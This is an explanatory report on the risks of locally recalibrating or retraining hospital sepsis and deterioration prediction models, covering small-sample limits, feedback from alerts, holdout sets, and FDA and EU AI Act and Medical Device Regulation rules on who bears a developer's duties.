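Even all four years of data would not have been enough for reliable local recalibration at either rural hospital. After local recalibration, the academic centre had an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of 1.05, close to the ideal values of 0 and 1. At the rural hospitals, local recalibration brought predictions closer to the ideal but made results more variable. Pooling the three hospitals' data hardly helped, because 88% to 97% of the admissions came from the academic centre. Resampling the same patients to reach a large enough sample worked at the larger rural hospital but not at the smaller one. Recalibration also could not have improved the smaller hospital's low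 AUROC.

Brown and colleagues propose adding synthetic patients, which a neural network or a statistical model generates after learning from real ones. They tested this on intensive care records from across the United States, grouping hospitals by region and size. They built the model at the largest hospitals in each region, which served as the main site. The table covers the four groups of smaller hospitals in the Northeast and the South that had too few patients. It shows how far each group's slope and intercept were from the ideal values, so lower is better.

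| Data used for recalibration | Northeast, group 1 | Northeast, group 2 | Northeast, group 3 | South, smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main site's patients | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| All sites' patients | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| The group's own patients | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Synthetic patients added (best of three generators) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

In the South, recalibrating on the group's own patients made the predictions far worse than using the main site's version unchanged. In the Northeast, recalibrating helped a great deal, even though those groups had fewer patients. So a hospital can't tell from its patient numbers alone whether recalibration will help or harm.

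Synthetic patients alone were not the best option in any column, though a mixture of synthetic and resampled patients did best in the third northeastern group. Synthetic patients did better in a second test on randomly chosen hospitals, but often by small margins. The evidence for using them is mixed, and pooling data from similar hospitals may work as well or better.

A more established safeguard is to change as little as possible. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (2022), a review of published advice, reports that building new models on small datasets leads to overfitting, and that there is a consensus for updating a reasonable existing model instead.

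### When alerts change the outcomes

Collecting data on more patients does not help if the alerts have changed those patients' outcomes. Suppose a hospital's deterioration alert flags 100 patients. Under ordinary care, 40 of them would end up in intensive care or die, but staff respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of those events. The records then show only 10 events among the 100 flagged patients. The measured PPV drops from 40% to 10%, although the model is as accurate as before and the alerts helped 30 people.

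If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will learn that such patients have a 10% risk. With an alert threshold of 20%, the next 100 similar patients will set off no alerts, and 40 of them will deteriorate. Recalibration could do the same damage by lowering the high scores to match the new outcomes. The error grows as the response to the alerts becomes more effective.

Stanford Hospital's response to EDI alerts appears to have reduced escalations enough that a model retrained on those records could learn that patients just above the alert threshold are safer than patients just below it.

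In 2023, Akhil Vaid of Mount Sinai in New York and colleagues simulated retraining, using 130,000 intensive care admissions at two health systems. After retraining, the specificity of a model that predicted deaths fell by 9% to 39%, HealthDay (2023) reports. Using one model can also make the training data for another misleading. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that if a model helps staff prevent sepsis, it also prevents some deaths, so a mortality model trained on those patients will learn the wrong relationships. A hospital that uses both a sepsis alert and the EDI could therefore make one less accurate by retraining it on patients whom staff treated in response to the other.

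Feedback can also lead a hospital to reject a good model. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated extra treatment for patients flagged by a real model that predicts deterioration on hospital wards. As they made the treatment more frequent and more effective, the model's apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions never changed. It fell below 0.5 because the simulated treatment prevented events among patients with high scores, so the remaining events were mostly among patients with low scores.

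They also derived a correction. In slightly simplified notation,

true PPV = observed PPV − E / A

where A is the share of patients with an alert and E is the change in the overall event rate that the alerts caused. If the 100 flagged patients were among 1,000 in total, A is 0.1. Preventing 30 events makes E equal to −0.03, so the true PPV is 0.10 + 0.03 / 0.1, or 40%.

The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires a reliable estimate of how much the treatment helps, which is hard to get from ordinary records. It also works only for models that make one prediction per patient or hospital stay, which rules out Epic's sepsis models.

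Feedback from sepsis alerts can also have the opposite effect. If alerts helped create the cases they seemed to predict, as may have happened in Houston, retraining on those records would reinforce the model's false alarms by counting them as correct predictions.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

Feedback can be more dangerous when staff use a score to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients die without ECMO. After retraining, the model gives such patients no chance of survival, so the hospital keeps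 excluding them even if ECMO improves enough to save some of them.

The usual accuracy measures can miss this harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the shortest expected survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. They then die sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and the other patients and raises the model's AUROC. The manager who rations intensive care beds by sepsis score could produce a similar result.

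They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after staff start using it, its use has not changed anyone's outcome. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference. The proof assumes a simple setting, in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and now treats according to a threshold. Still, it gives hospitals good reason not to recalibrate automatically when predictions drift after an alert goes live, because the drift may mean the alert is working.

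### Evidence from models in use

Much of this evidence comes from theory and simulation, and results from real systems are harder to interpret. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a 2023 review, found only three studies that reported a sepsis model's performance after deployment. Performance fell markedly in two and improved in one. Feedback could explain the declines, but so could dataset shift.

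Scotland has the clearest real case of retraining under these conditions. Its health service calculates a score called SPARRA for most of the population to predict emergency hospital admissions over the next year. Family doctors have been able to see the third version since about 2012. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained the fourth version on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors may already have been acting on the third (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). If extra care kept some high-risk patients out of hospital, the fourth version may underestimate how dangerous their risk factors are.

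The new version had a slightly higher AUROC (0.80 compared with 0.78) and better calibration. Neither result rules out the problem, because the researchers tested the new version on records from the same period. They suggest showing doctors the higher of the two versions' scores, which would protect patients whose risk the new version underestimates but would slightly reduce accuracy.

In the same study, a model trained on 2014 data predicted admissions about as well in 2017 as in 2015. A hospital should therefore confirm that its model has deteriorated before taking on the risks of retraining it.

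Retraining does not always make a model worse. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), a theoretical paper, a repeatedly retrained model stabilizes if it has little influence on the data. For example, an alert that staff mostly ignore will do little harm to its own training data. But a stable score can still mislead doctors. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score could settle at 30%, which would match the patient's actual risk but lead to less treatment than a 50% risk calls for.

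### Withholding scores from some patients

The most direct safeguard against feedback is a holdout set, a group of patients whose scores clinicians never see. These patients receive ordinary care, and the hospital retrains the model only on their records. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposed the idea and noted that its main drawback is that these patients lose any benefit of the score.

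In the earlier example, alerts prevented 30 events among the hospital's 1,000 patients. If the hospital withheld scores from a random 10%, about three patients would have an event that an alert could have prevented. A smaller holdout set would harm fewer people but produce a less accurate model for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the total harm at the best holdout size grows as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. Eight times as many patients would mean only about four times the harm, so a holdout set is easier to justify for a developer or a large network than for one small hospital.

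Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, favour holdout sets in general but say they are not yet standard practice. Random selection gives the best data, but asking for consent would probably make the group unrepresentative. They also say that if withholding a score could directly harm patients, even consent might not justify it. This is a serious obstacle to using a holdout set with any sepsis alert that works. Support for holdout sets is so far mathematical and numerical, not clinical.

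A hospital can avoid withholding scores by retraining on records from before the alerts began or from a silent run. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends silent runs for measuring local accuracy, because changes after the alerts go live may reflect the response to them. But these records go out of date, and they are clean only if no other model influenced care at the time. A hospital that tuned ESM v2 on records from years when its ESM v1 alerts were live may already have had this problem.

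### Losing the developer's support

A hospital that modifies a model also takes over some of the developer's work. The effect of this on patients is harder to measure than the effects of small samples or feedback, but Epic's models show how problems could arise.

Suppose a hospital wrote its own software rule to raise an alert whenever the ESM v1 score reached 6. If it moved to ESM v2 and kept the rule, staff would get far too many alerts, because the new scores are on a different scale and need a much higher threshold. A rescaling formula fitted to the old scores would fail for the same reason. A hospital that has refitted a model itself has to repeat that work for each new release or stay on an old version.

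Reproducing a model can be difficult even for the people who built it. Privacy rules prevented Liley and colleagues from moving the trained SPARRA model out of the secure system where they had developed it, so they had to retrain it elsewhere. Software differences kept the new version from matching the original exactly, and they had to check its accuracy again.

A hospital that modifies a model also loses the benefit of other hospitals' results. Patel and colleagues could pool studies of the EDI because they all tested the same product. A hospital with its own version could not rely on that average, and its results would not help anyone else judge the original. Evidence on some products is already limited. In the same review, Patel and colleagues found only three studies they could pool for Epic's end-of-life index and two for its model of missed appointments.

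A developer's safety notices may also stop applying to an adapted model. Epic tells hospitals to disregard ESM v2 scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count, because its tests found those scores unstable. A hospital that rebuilt the model could not assume that its version had the same fault, or that this was the only one. Epic's later warnings would not cover faults the hospital introduced.

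A sensible safeguard is to record every change and run the developer's version silently beside the modified one. The hospital can then test each new release against both and see which patients only one version flags. Such testing matters because *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, a 2026 study of simulated updates at two American academic centres, found that an update can reduce the share of cases a model's alerts catch. The case for running both versions rests mostly on good engineering practice. Many hospitals would have little existing process to build on, since *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, found that models in clinical use often had no strategy for updates.

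## What may a US hospital change under FDA rules?

A hospital that alters a model takes over some of the developer's work and, in the United States, may also take over the developer's legal duties. The FDA's medical device rules mostly apply to whoever makes the device. Doctors have wide freedom to use a device on patients its developer did not have in mind, and hospitals can use the settings the developer offers. The law is much less clear about a hospital that changes the software itself.

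### When software is a medical device

US law treats software as a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so the same code can be a device in one use and not in another. Software that estimates patients' risk of sepsis to help managers plan next week's staffing is probably not a device, because the law excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility. If the software instead shows those estimates to nurses as sepsis warnings, it probably is a device.

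In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress also excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
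3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is particularly hard for alerts to meet. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the inputs are, how they built and tested the algorithm, and how well it performed, even if the software is proprietary. But no explanation is enough if the decision is urgent, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. The agency is also concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure.

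### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, was stricter. It treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which fails the third criterion. It also listed tools that predict sepsis or patient deterioration as devices, according to TechTarget's *FDA Releases Guidance on AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Tools*. Critics petitioned the FDA, arguing that it had exceeded the statute. National Law Review reports that the agency rejected one petition in January 2025, then loosened some of the same positions a year later. The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

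One change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion if it provides a specific diagnosis or treatment, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the software is still legally a device and that the FDA could later reverse this policy.

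The other change concerns urgent decisions. Under the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, explain that the agency has removed urgency from its reading of the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth. (The FDA's own examples are less tidy. Several still cite time-critical decisions as a reason for failing both.)

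The new discretion doesn't cover sepsis alerts, even though they usually give one output. It covers only software that meets the fourth criterion, and the FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail that criterion. The agency's paired examples show how much urgency matters.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | The FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
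| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

The FDA does not say where the line falls between 24 hours and 90 days. A model that predicts readmission within 30 days, for example, has a fairly good but not certain case for discretion.

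The rules are clearer for acute alerts. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a clinician, and software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to identify deterioration. Hourly readings count as a pattern, which the first criterion rules out, whereas routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not. A deterioration model that used only routine vital signs might therefore meet the first criterion, but it would still fail the fourth if staff had to respond urgently.

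This is the FDA's interpretation, which does not bind developers or courts. A developer can argue that its alert meets the four criteria in the statute, although the FDA's example of an alert that fails them describes its product almost exactly.

### Which sepsis tools have FDA authorisation?

The FDA has authorised at least two sepsis tools, the Sepsis ImmunoScore and Bayesian Health's alert. They are among roughly 1,450 AI devices it has authorised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most of these devices came to market through the 510(k) process, in which a developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

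It is unclear whether ESM v1, ESM v2 or the EDI has FDA authorisation. Their functions closely match the FDA's examples of devices, so the agency would probably regard all three as devices under its current guidance. If Epic did not obtain authorisation, it did not necessarily break any rule. When it released ESM v1 in 2018, the FDA had published only a draft of its guidance on decision support, and the final version, which listed sepsis tools, came out in 2022.

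A hospital that uses these models should ask Epic about their regulatory status and check the FDA's public list of AI devices, because the law's main protection for clinicians who depart from a device's intended use applies only to legally marketed devices.

### Doctors' freedom to use a device

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not allow the FDA to interfere with a practitioner who prescribes or administers a legally marketed device to a patient for any condition, as long as the practitioner has a legitimate professional relationship with that patient. States regulate doctors and the FDA regulates products, so a doctor who makes a poor choice of device answers to the state medical board, and possibly to a court, rather than to the FDA.

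This protection fits a doctor who decides to use a device on one patient. It is harder to apply to an alert that automatically scores everyone on a ward, because a committee or a data team may have switched it on before any doctor met the patients. The hospital can argue that doctors still decide how to treat each patient, and that the alert is one of many tools the hospital gives them. The statute's wording does not clearly settle the question.

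The protection is also limited to using a device and doesn't cover altering one. For alterations, the relevant FDA regulation is 21 CFR 807.65(d), which exempts licensed practitioners, including physicians and dentists, from registering as device manufacturers if they make or alter devices "solely for use in their practice". This exemption matters because many of the FDA's other requirements depend on registration.

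The FDA's 2022 policy on medical apps gives the example of a doctor who creates an app that records heart rhythms through a smartphone and gives it to patients. The doctor is not a manufacturer, even if colleagues in the same group practice or telehealth network also give the app to their patients. But the doctor becomes a manufacturer if they distribute the app and promote it for general use by other physicians.

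### Does the exemption cover a hospital's data scientists?

A physician who retrains a model alone and uses it only on their own patients fits the exemption well. Hospitals more often employ data scientists to do this work, with doctors advising them. Health Law Advisor, a blog from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, argues that the exemption probably does not protect these hospitals.

The firm mainly argues that if the exemption applied, nobody would oversee the software, and it thinks the FDA would be unwilling to leave such a gap. The exemption leaves practitioners to the state medical boards, which license and discipline doctors and are not set up to review software written by engineers. In some states, a corporation cannot practise medicine at all, so a hospital there could hardly claim that its software team was doing so. Advice from doctors does not change the argument, since commercial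 developers consult doctors too.

In 2011 the FDA issued a rule on medical device data systems, which store, transfer and display data from other devices. According to the passage that Health Law Advisor quotes, a purchaser does not become a manufacturer by configuring or modifying such a system within the manufacturer's instructions, specifications and intended use. A user who modifies it outside the manufacturer's specifications becomes one, even if the modification is "for purposes of the user's clinical practice". The FDA added that a hospital that develops its own software for these functions and uses it clinically is also a manufacturer.

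The 2011 statement seems to contradict the exemption, which protects alterations for use in a practitioner's own practice. The two are consistent if the exemption protects individual licensed practitioners and the statement applies to institutions. That reading supports the firm's conclusion.

A hospital has counterarguments. The 2011 rule was about simple data systems, and the law firm, not the FDA, extends its reasoning to other medical software. The app policy also allows a whole group practice to share an altered device, and a hospital that employs hundreds of doctors could describe itself as one. The exemption's wording does not require a doctor to write the code personally.

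The firm's reading is probably the safer one to plan around. Epstein Becker Green had petitioned the FDA to claim less authority over decision support software, so it is not inclined to exaggerate that authority. The reading also has a precedent. When hospitals cleaned and reused single-use medical devices, the FDA treated this as manufacturing, and Congress confirmed the agency's authority in 2002. Still, this is one firm's opinion about an unclear area of law, and the FDA's 2026 guidance does not settle the question.

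### Remanufacturing

A hospital that alters an existing device may also be remanufacturing it. The FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) defines this as doing anything to a finished device that significantly changes its performance or safety specifications, or its intended use. Servicing returns a device to its original specifications. The FDA distinguishes the two by what someone did to the device, regardless of whether they call themselves a servicer or a manufacturer.

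Performance specifications are the characteristics, such as accuracy, that the original manufacturer set for the device, including those in the labelling. Safety specifications include features such as alarms. A change is generally significant if it takes the device outside these specifications, creates a new risk or significantly alters an existing one. Several small changes can also add up to a significant one.

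Even an improvement can count as remanufacturing. Suppose a hospital retrains a sepsis model and raises its sensitivity from 60% to 75% with no loss of specificity. Patients may well be better off, but the FDA could regard this as remanufacturing because the hospital has changed the device's performance. In one of the agency's examples, a repairer replaces an endoscope's cracked lens with a better one that the same company uses in another authorised model. This is remanufacturing because the endoscope no longer has its original optical specifications.

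The FDA considers many software changes likely to be remanufacturing. In its three software examples, installing a patch that the manufacturer authorised is not remanufacturing, but letting a technician control a device remotely and making a device run on Linux instead of Windows both are. The agency provides a flowchart for judging changes to physical parts but advises against using it for software, because traditional statistics cannot determine the probability of a software failure.

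*Remanufacturing of Medical Devices, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation (Wilder, 2024), lists software activities that are likely to be acceptable, such as installing the manufacturer's updates, restoring a previous configuration and running diagnostics. None of these examples involves retraining a model. The list also includes anything the manufacturer explicitly authorises that keeps the device within its specifications and intended use. Retraining with the developer's own tool could therefore qualify if the new version still meets those specifications. The list does not include retraining without the developer's permission.

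A remanufacturer has the same duties as the original manufacturer. It must register with the FDA, list the device, obtain any authorisation the device needs, report injuries and malfunctions, report certain corrections and recalls, run a quality system and meet the labelling rules. A large academic hospital might manage this for one important model, but most hospitals would find it very hard. The FDA therefore recommends that anyone who alters a device record the change and why it was or was not remanufacturing, with test results to support that decision.

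### Can a change plan cover tuning at each hospital?

The FDA's system is designed for devices that stay largely the same after authorisation. A developer that wants to make a significant change normally needs to submit it for review, which is awkward for models that benefit from regular retraining. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting developers submit a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

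A change plan describes the changes the developer will make and how it will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan must include performance requirements, and the developer may have to update the labelling or notify users. For devices that went through the FDA's strictest approval process, the device must also remain safe and effective after a change.

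In principle, a plan could cover tuning at each hospital. The changes have to be planned, but they do not have to produce an identical model everywhere. A developer could submit a fixed retraining procedure, a minimum number of local patients, and accuracy limits that every local version must meet. Epic already gives hospitals a fixed procedure for tuning ESM v2. (This does not mean that Epic has an FDA-accepted plan.)

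Testing every local version would be the difficult part. A developer can test an ordinary update once before releasing it to all its customers, but tuning at 100 hospitals produces 100 models to test. Small hospitals may have too few sepsis cases to show that their version meets the limits. A sensible plan would keep them on the standard version unless they could pool data with similar hospitals.

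A change plan is part of the developer's submission and covers only the changes described there, so a hospital cannot use it to authorise changes of its own. If a hospital's data team retrains the model by a method the plan doesn't describe, the plan doesn't protect the hospital, even if the results are better. The developer can let hospitals tune the model, but under the remanufacturing guidance it remains responsible for meeting the FDA's requirements.

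### Four changes a hospital might make

A hospital can be confident that FDA rules allow it to choose an alert threshold within the range the developer permits, because the software stays within its specifications and the developer has authorised the choice. This would include setting its own threshold for ESM v2, as Epic allows.

If the developer has fixed the threshold, a hospital that moves it could be remanufacturing the device, even if it only wants fewer false alarms. Moving the threshold would change the alert's sensitivity and specificity, which are performance specifications if the developer states them in the labelling. A hospital that writes its own rule to silence repeat alerts could also be remanufacturing, because the FDA counts alarms among a device's safety features.

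Suppose a paediatrician wants to use Bayesian Health's alert, which the FDA cleared for adults, on a 15-year-old. The device is legally marketed, so the statute protects the paediatrician's decision to use it for this patient, but that protection is not evidence that the alert works in children.

The protection is less certain if the hospital switches the alert on for its whole children's ward, because it is then making a general decision rather than treating a particular patient. The hospital's position also depends on whether staff have to alter the software. If the software accepts patients of any age, they are using an unaltered device off-label. If they have to remove an age limit, they are altering a safety control and may be changing the device's intended use, so the FDA could well consider the change remanufacturing.

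Local retraining is the most uncertain of the four. A hospital can safely follow a developer's retraining procedure if the FDA has accepted it, either in the original authorisation or in a change plan. If the FDA has not reviewed the procedure, the developer faces more risk than the hospital, though the hospital could end up using a version that lacks authorisation. Hospitals that tune ESM v2 with Epic's tool can't tell which case applies until they know the model's FDA status.

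A hospital that retrains an authorised model without the developer is probably remanufacturing it, because the new version will perform differently. The hospital's best defence is the exemption for practitioners, which is strong for a physician working alone but doubtful for a data science team. Hospitals with data science teams therefore face the most regulatory risk, although they are the best equipped to retrain a model properly.

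A hospital might still face this problem if it leaves the model alone and applies its own formula to the scores. If the formula's output triggers a sepsis alert, the formula is software for detecting a life-threatening condition, and the FDA could treat it as a new device made by the hospital. The guidance does not cover this case, and the agency might reasonably take less interest in a simple recalibration than in a new model.

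If the hospital shares the retrained model with another hospital, it can no longer argue that it altered the model solely for its own practice, which was its best argument for the exemption. It would probably need to register as a manufacturer and obtain authorisation for its version, even if it charged nothing. It would also need the developer's permission if the contract restricts copying.

The rules are less clear about sharing an altered device within one health system. The FDA lets doctors in a group practice or telehealth network share an altered device, and a system such as Mass General Brigham could argue that its nine hospitals are a single practice. The argument is weaker if the hospitals are separate companies with separate medical staffs. A hospital that wants others to benefit from its data could instead offer the data to the developer, subject to privacy rules, and the developer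 could retrain the model and seek any authorisation the new version needs.

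## When does European law treat a deployer as the provider?

European law addresses hospitals that modify someone else's software more directly than American law does. The EU AI Act lists deployers among those who can take on the provider's duties. The Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, can impose similar duties on anyone who alters a device. Neither law bans a hospital from retraining a sepsis model, but either can make the hospital responsible for the new version as if it had built it.

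### The default division of duties

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system is responsible for its design. The provider's duties include managing risks, checking the training data, documenting the system, making human oversight possible, and ensuring that the system is accurate and robust. The provider has to demonstrate that it has met these requirements in a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market. For many medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body carries out that assessment.

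Article 26 gives the deployer a lighter set of duties. The deployer must take appropriate measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If the deployer has reason to think that following the instructions could endanger people's health, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. Switching off an alert, as Michigan did in 2020, can therefore be a legal duty.

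A medical AI system is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party conformity assessment. Most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment under the device rules, so a sepsis alert would almost certainly be high-risk.

### Three ways to become the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, an official online text of the amended article, lists three ways in which a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

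1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk as a result.

Under the first rule, a hospital that puts its logo on a licensed sepsis alert could become the provider without changing any code, although a contract can leave the duties with the original company. The third rule would cover a hospital that uses risk estimates from staffing forecast software as sepsis warnings.

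A deployer that becomes the provider has to meet all the requirements, including a conformity assessment. The original provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", but it is still responsible for the copies its other customers use.

### What counts as a substantial modification?

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, made after the AI system went on the market or into use. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

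A change that the provider foresaw and assessed is therefore not a substantial modification, even if it is large. Under Article 43(4), the same is true of changes to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. A provider could use this rule to cover local tuning, much as an American developer could use a change plan. But a hospital may not know what the provider assessed, because the instructions for use may not reproduce the whole conformity assessment.

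It is less clear whether an improvement can be a substantial modification. The definition requires only that a change affects compliance, not that it makes the system worse. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, traces the concept to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. CERRE condenses the handbook's approach into a rule of thumb that a change is substantial if it calls for extra safeguards because it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, adds a hazard or makes the product riskier.

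If regulators follow that rule, a hospital that makes a sepsis model more accurate by retraining it might not become the provider, although the FDA could regard the same improvement as remanufacturing. The hospital would still have to check that accuracy had not fallen for any group of patients, since CERRE's examples of changes that can affect compliance include retraining that changes accuracy across subgroups.

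Off-label use of an unaltered system is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital switches on an adult sepsis alert in its children's ward. The definition covers "a change to an AI system", and nobody has changed the software. The intended purpose is also defined by the provider's documents, which the hospital cannot rewrite. On this reading, the hospital has broken its duty to follow the instructions but has not become the provider.

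The opposite reading is that the hospital modifies the intended purpose by deciding to use the alert on children. This fits the third rule in Article 25, under which a new purpose can make a deployer the provider without any technical change, but that rule applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. CERRE considers it unsettled how far a deployer can widen a system's purpose within one category of high-risk use before the change becomes substantial.

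### Lowering a cut-off through the vendor's interface

One of CERRE's examples shows how much depends on the original assessment. A retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks job applicants. The retailer's human resources department uses the vendor's configuration interface to adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The department adds no new data or functions.

Even so, the system's risks may change. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. At the old cut-off, 30 men and 20 women reach the shortlist, so women are two-thirds as likely as men to get through. At the lower cut-off, the numbers are 45 and 40, and women are almost 90% as likely. The gap narrows in this case, but it could have widened with a different spread of scores.

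CERRE does not decide whether this is a substantial modification. The legal test is whether the vendor foresaw the change in its conformity assessment. The vendor can reasonably argue that it foresaw the change because it built the control, but the interface may allow settings that the assessment did not cover. A customer that chooses a cut-off of 60 remains a deployer if the vendor assessed cut-offs between 50 and 80. But if the vendor tested only 70 and left the control free to move from 0 to 100, a customer that chooses 40 may have made an unforeseen change. That customer would become the provider if the change also affected compliance, for example by making the system less accurate or more biased.

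The same reasoning applies to sepsis alerts. Hospitals need very different ESM v2 thresholds to catch the same share of cases, so an assessment of only a threshold of 25 would not cover many hospitals' settings. CERRE points out that the breadth of the initial assessment is a strategic choice for providers. A broad assessment costs the provider more but lets customers adapt the system freely, while a narrow one passes the cost of reassessment to customers. Before signing a contract, a hospital should therefore ask which settings the assessment covered.

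### What the original provider must hand over

A hospital that becomes the provider needs information that only the original company has. The AI Act already required that company to cooperate, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must now supply:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
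- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The amendments also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The original provider can still protect its trade secrets, though CERRE notes that nobody has yet settled how this limits the duty to share.

The duty does not apply if the original provider has stated clearly that its product "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". Vendors of lower-risk software have a strong incentive to include such a sentence in their terms, because it is easy to write and spares them the work of preparing documents and the risk of a fine. A vendor could also prohibit conversion by default and sell permission to customers who ask for it.

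The exception is sensible because, without it, a company that sells staffing software might have to help produce medical device documentation when one customer decides to use the product for sepsis warnings. A clear prohibition may also deter some customers from converting the software. But those who convert it anyway will get the least help, although they especially need to know how it fails. The vendor might know of a serious fault and have no duty under this article to tell them.

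The wording suggests that the exception does not help the vendor of a sepsis alert that is already high-risk, because nobody can change such a system "into" a high-risk one. The vendor would therefore have to cooperate if a hospital substantially modified the alert, even if the vendor's contract prohibits modification. The exception matters more for administrative software and general-purpose models.

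CERRE raises other questions about the exception, including where a vendor must state the prohibition and whether it must support the ban with technical safeguards. Article 25(4) requires companies that supply components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and assistance they will provide, and it has no matching exception. A vendor that has prohibited conversion might therefore still have to help if its software becomes part of a high-risk system. The act also does not seem to require a hospital that modifies a system to tell the original provider, which may not find out until the hospital asks it for documents.

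### The Medical Device Regulation

Hospitals already face this problem under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation. A person takes on the manufacturer's obligations if they change the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modify such a device in a way that means its compliance "may be affected".

That phrase is easier to satisfy than the AI Act's test, which requires that a change actually affect compliance. A hospital that retrains a model and finds that it still meets every requirement has a good argument under the AI Act that it has not become the provider. Under Article 16, a possible effect is enough, and retraining nearly always creates that possibility. Article 16 also has no explicit exception for changes the manufacturer foresaw. However, RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, explains that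 a manufacturer can have a range of future changes assessed in advance. A hospital that stays within that range is using the device as the manufacturer designed it.

Article 16 has an exception for adapting a device to an individual patient without changing its intended purpose. RAPS gives the example of a machine-learning bionic eye adjusted to restore one patient's sight. A hospital that retrains an alert for all its wards is not adapting it to an individual patient.

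A hospital has a better chance under the rules for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. RAPS explains that these rules can also cover an institution that modifies an existing device, or changes its purpose, for use on multiple patients. Article 5(5) of the regulation sets the conditions. The hospital must:

- meet the general safety and performance requirements that are relevant to the device
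- work under an appropriate quality management system
- justify why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance
- document the design and performance, and publish a declaration about the device
- review experience from clinical use and correct any problems
- not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale

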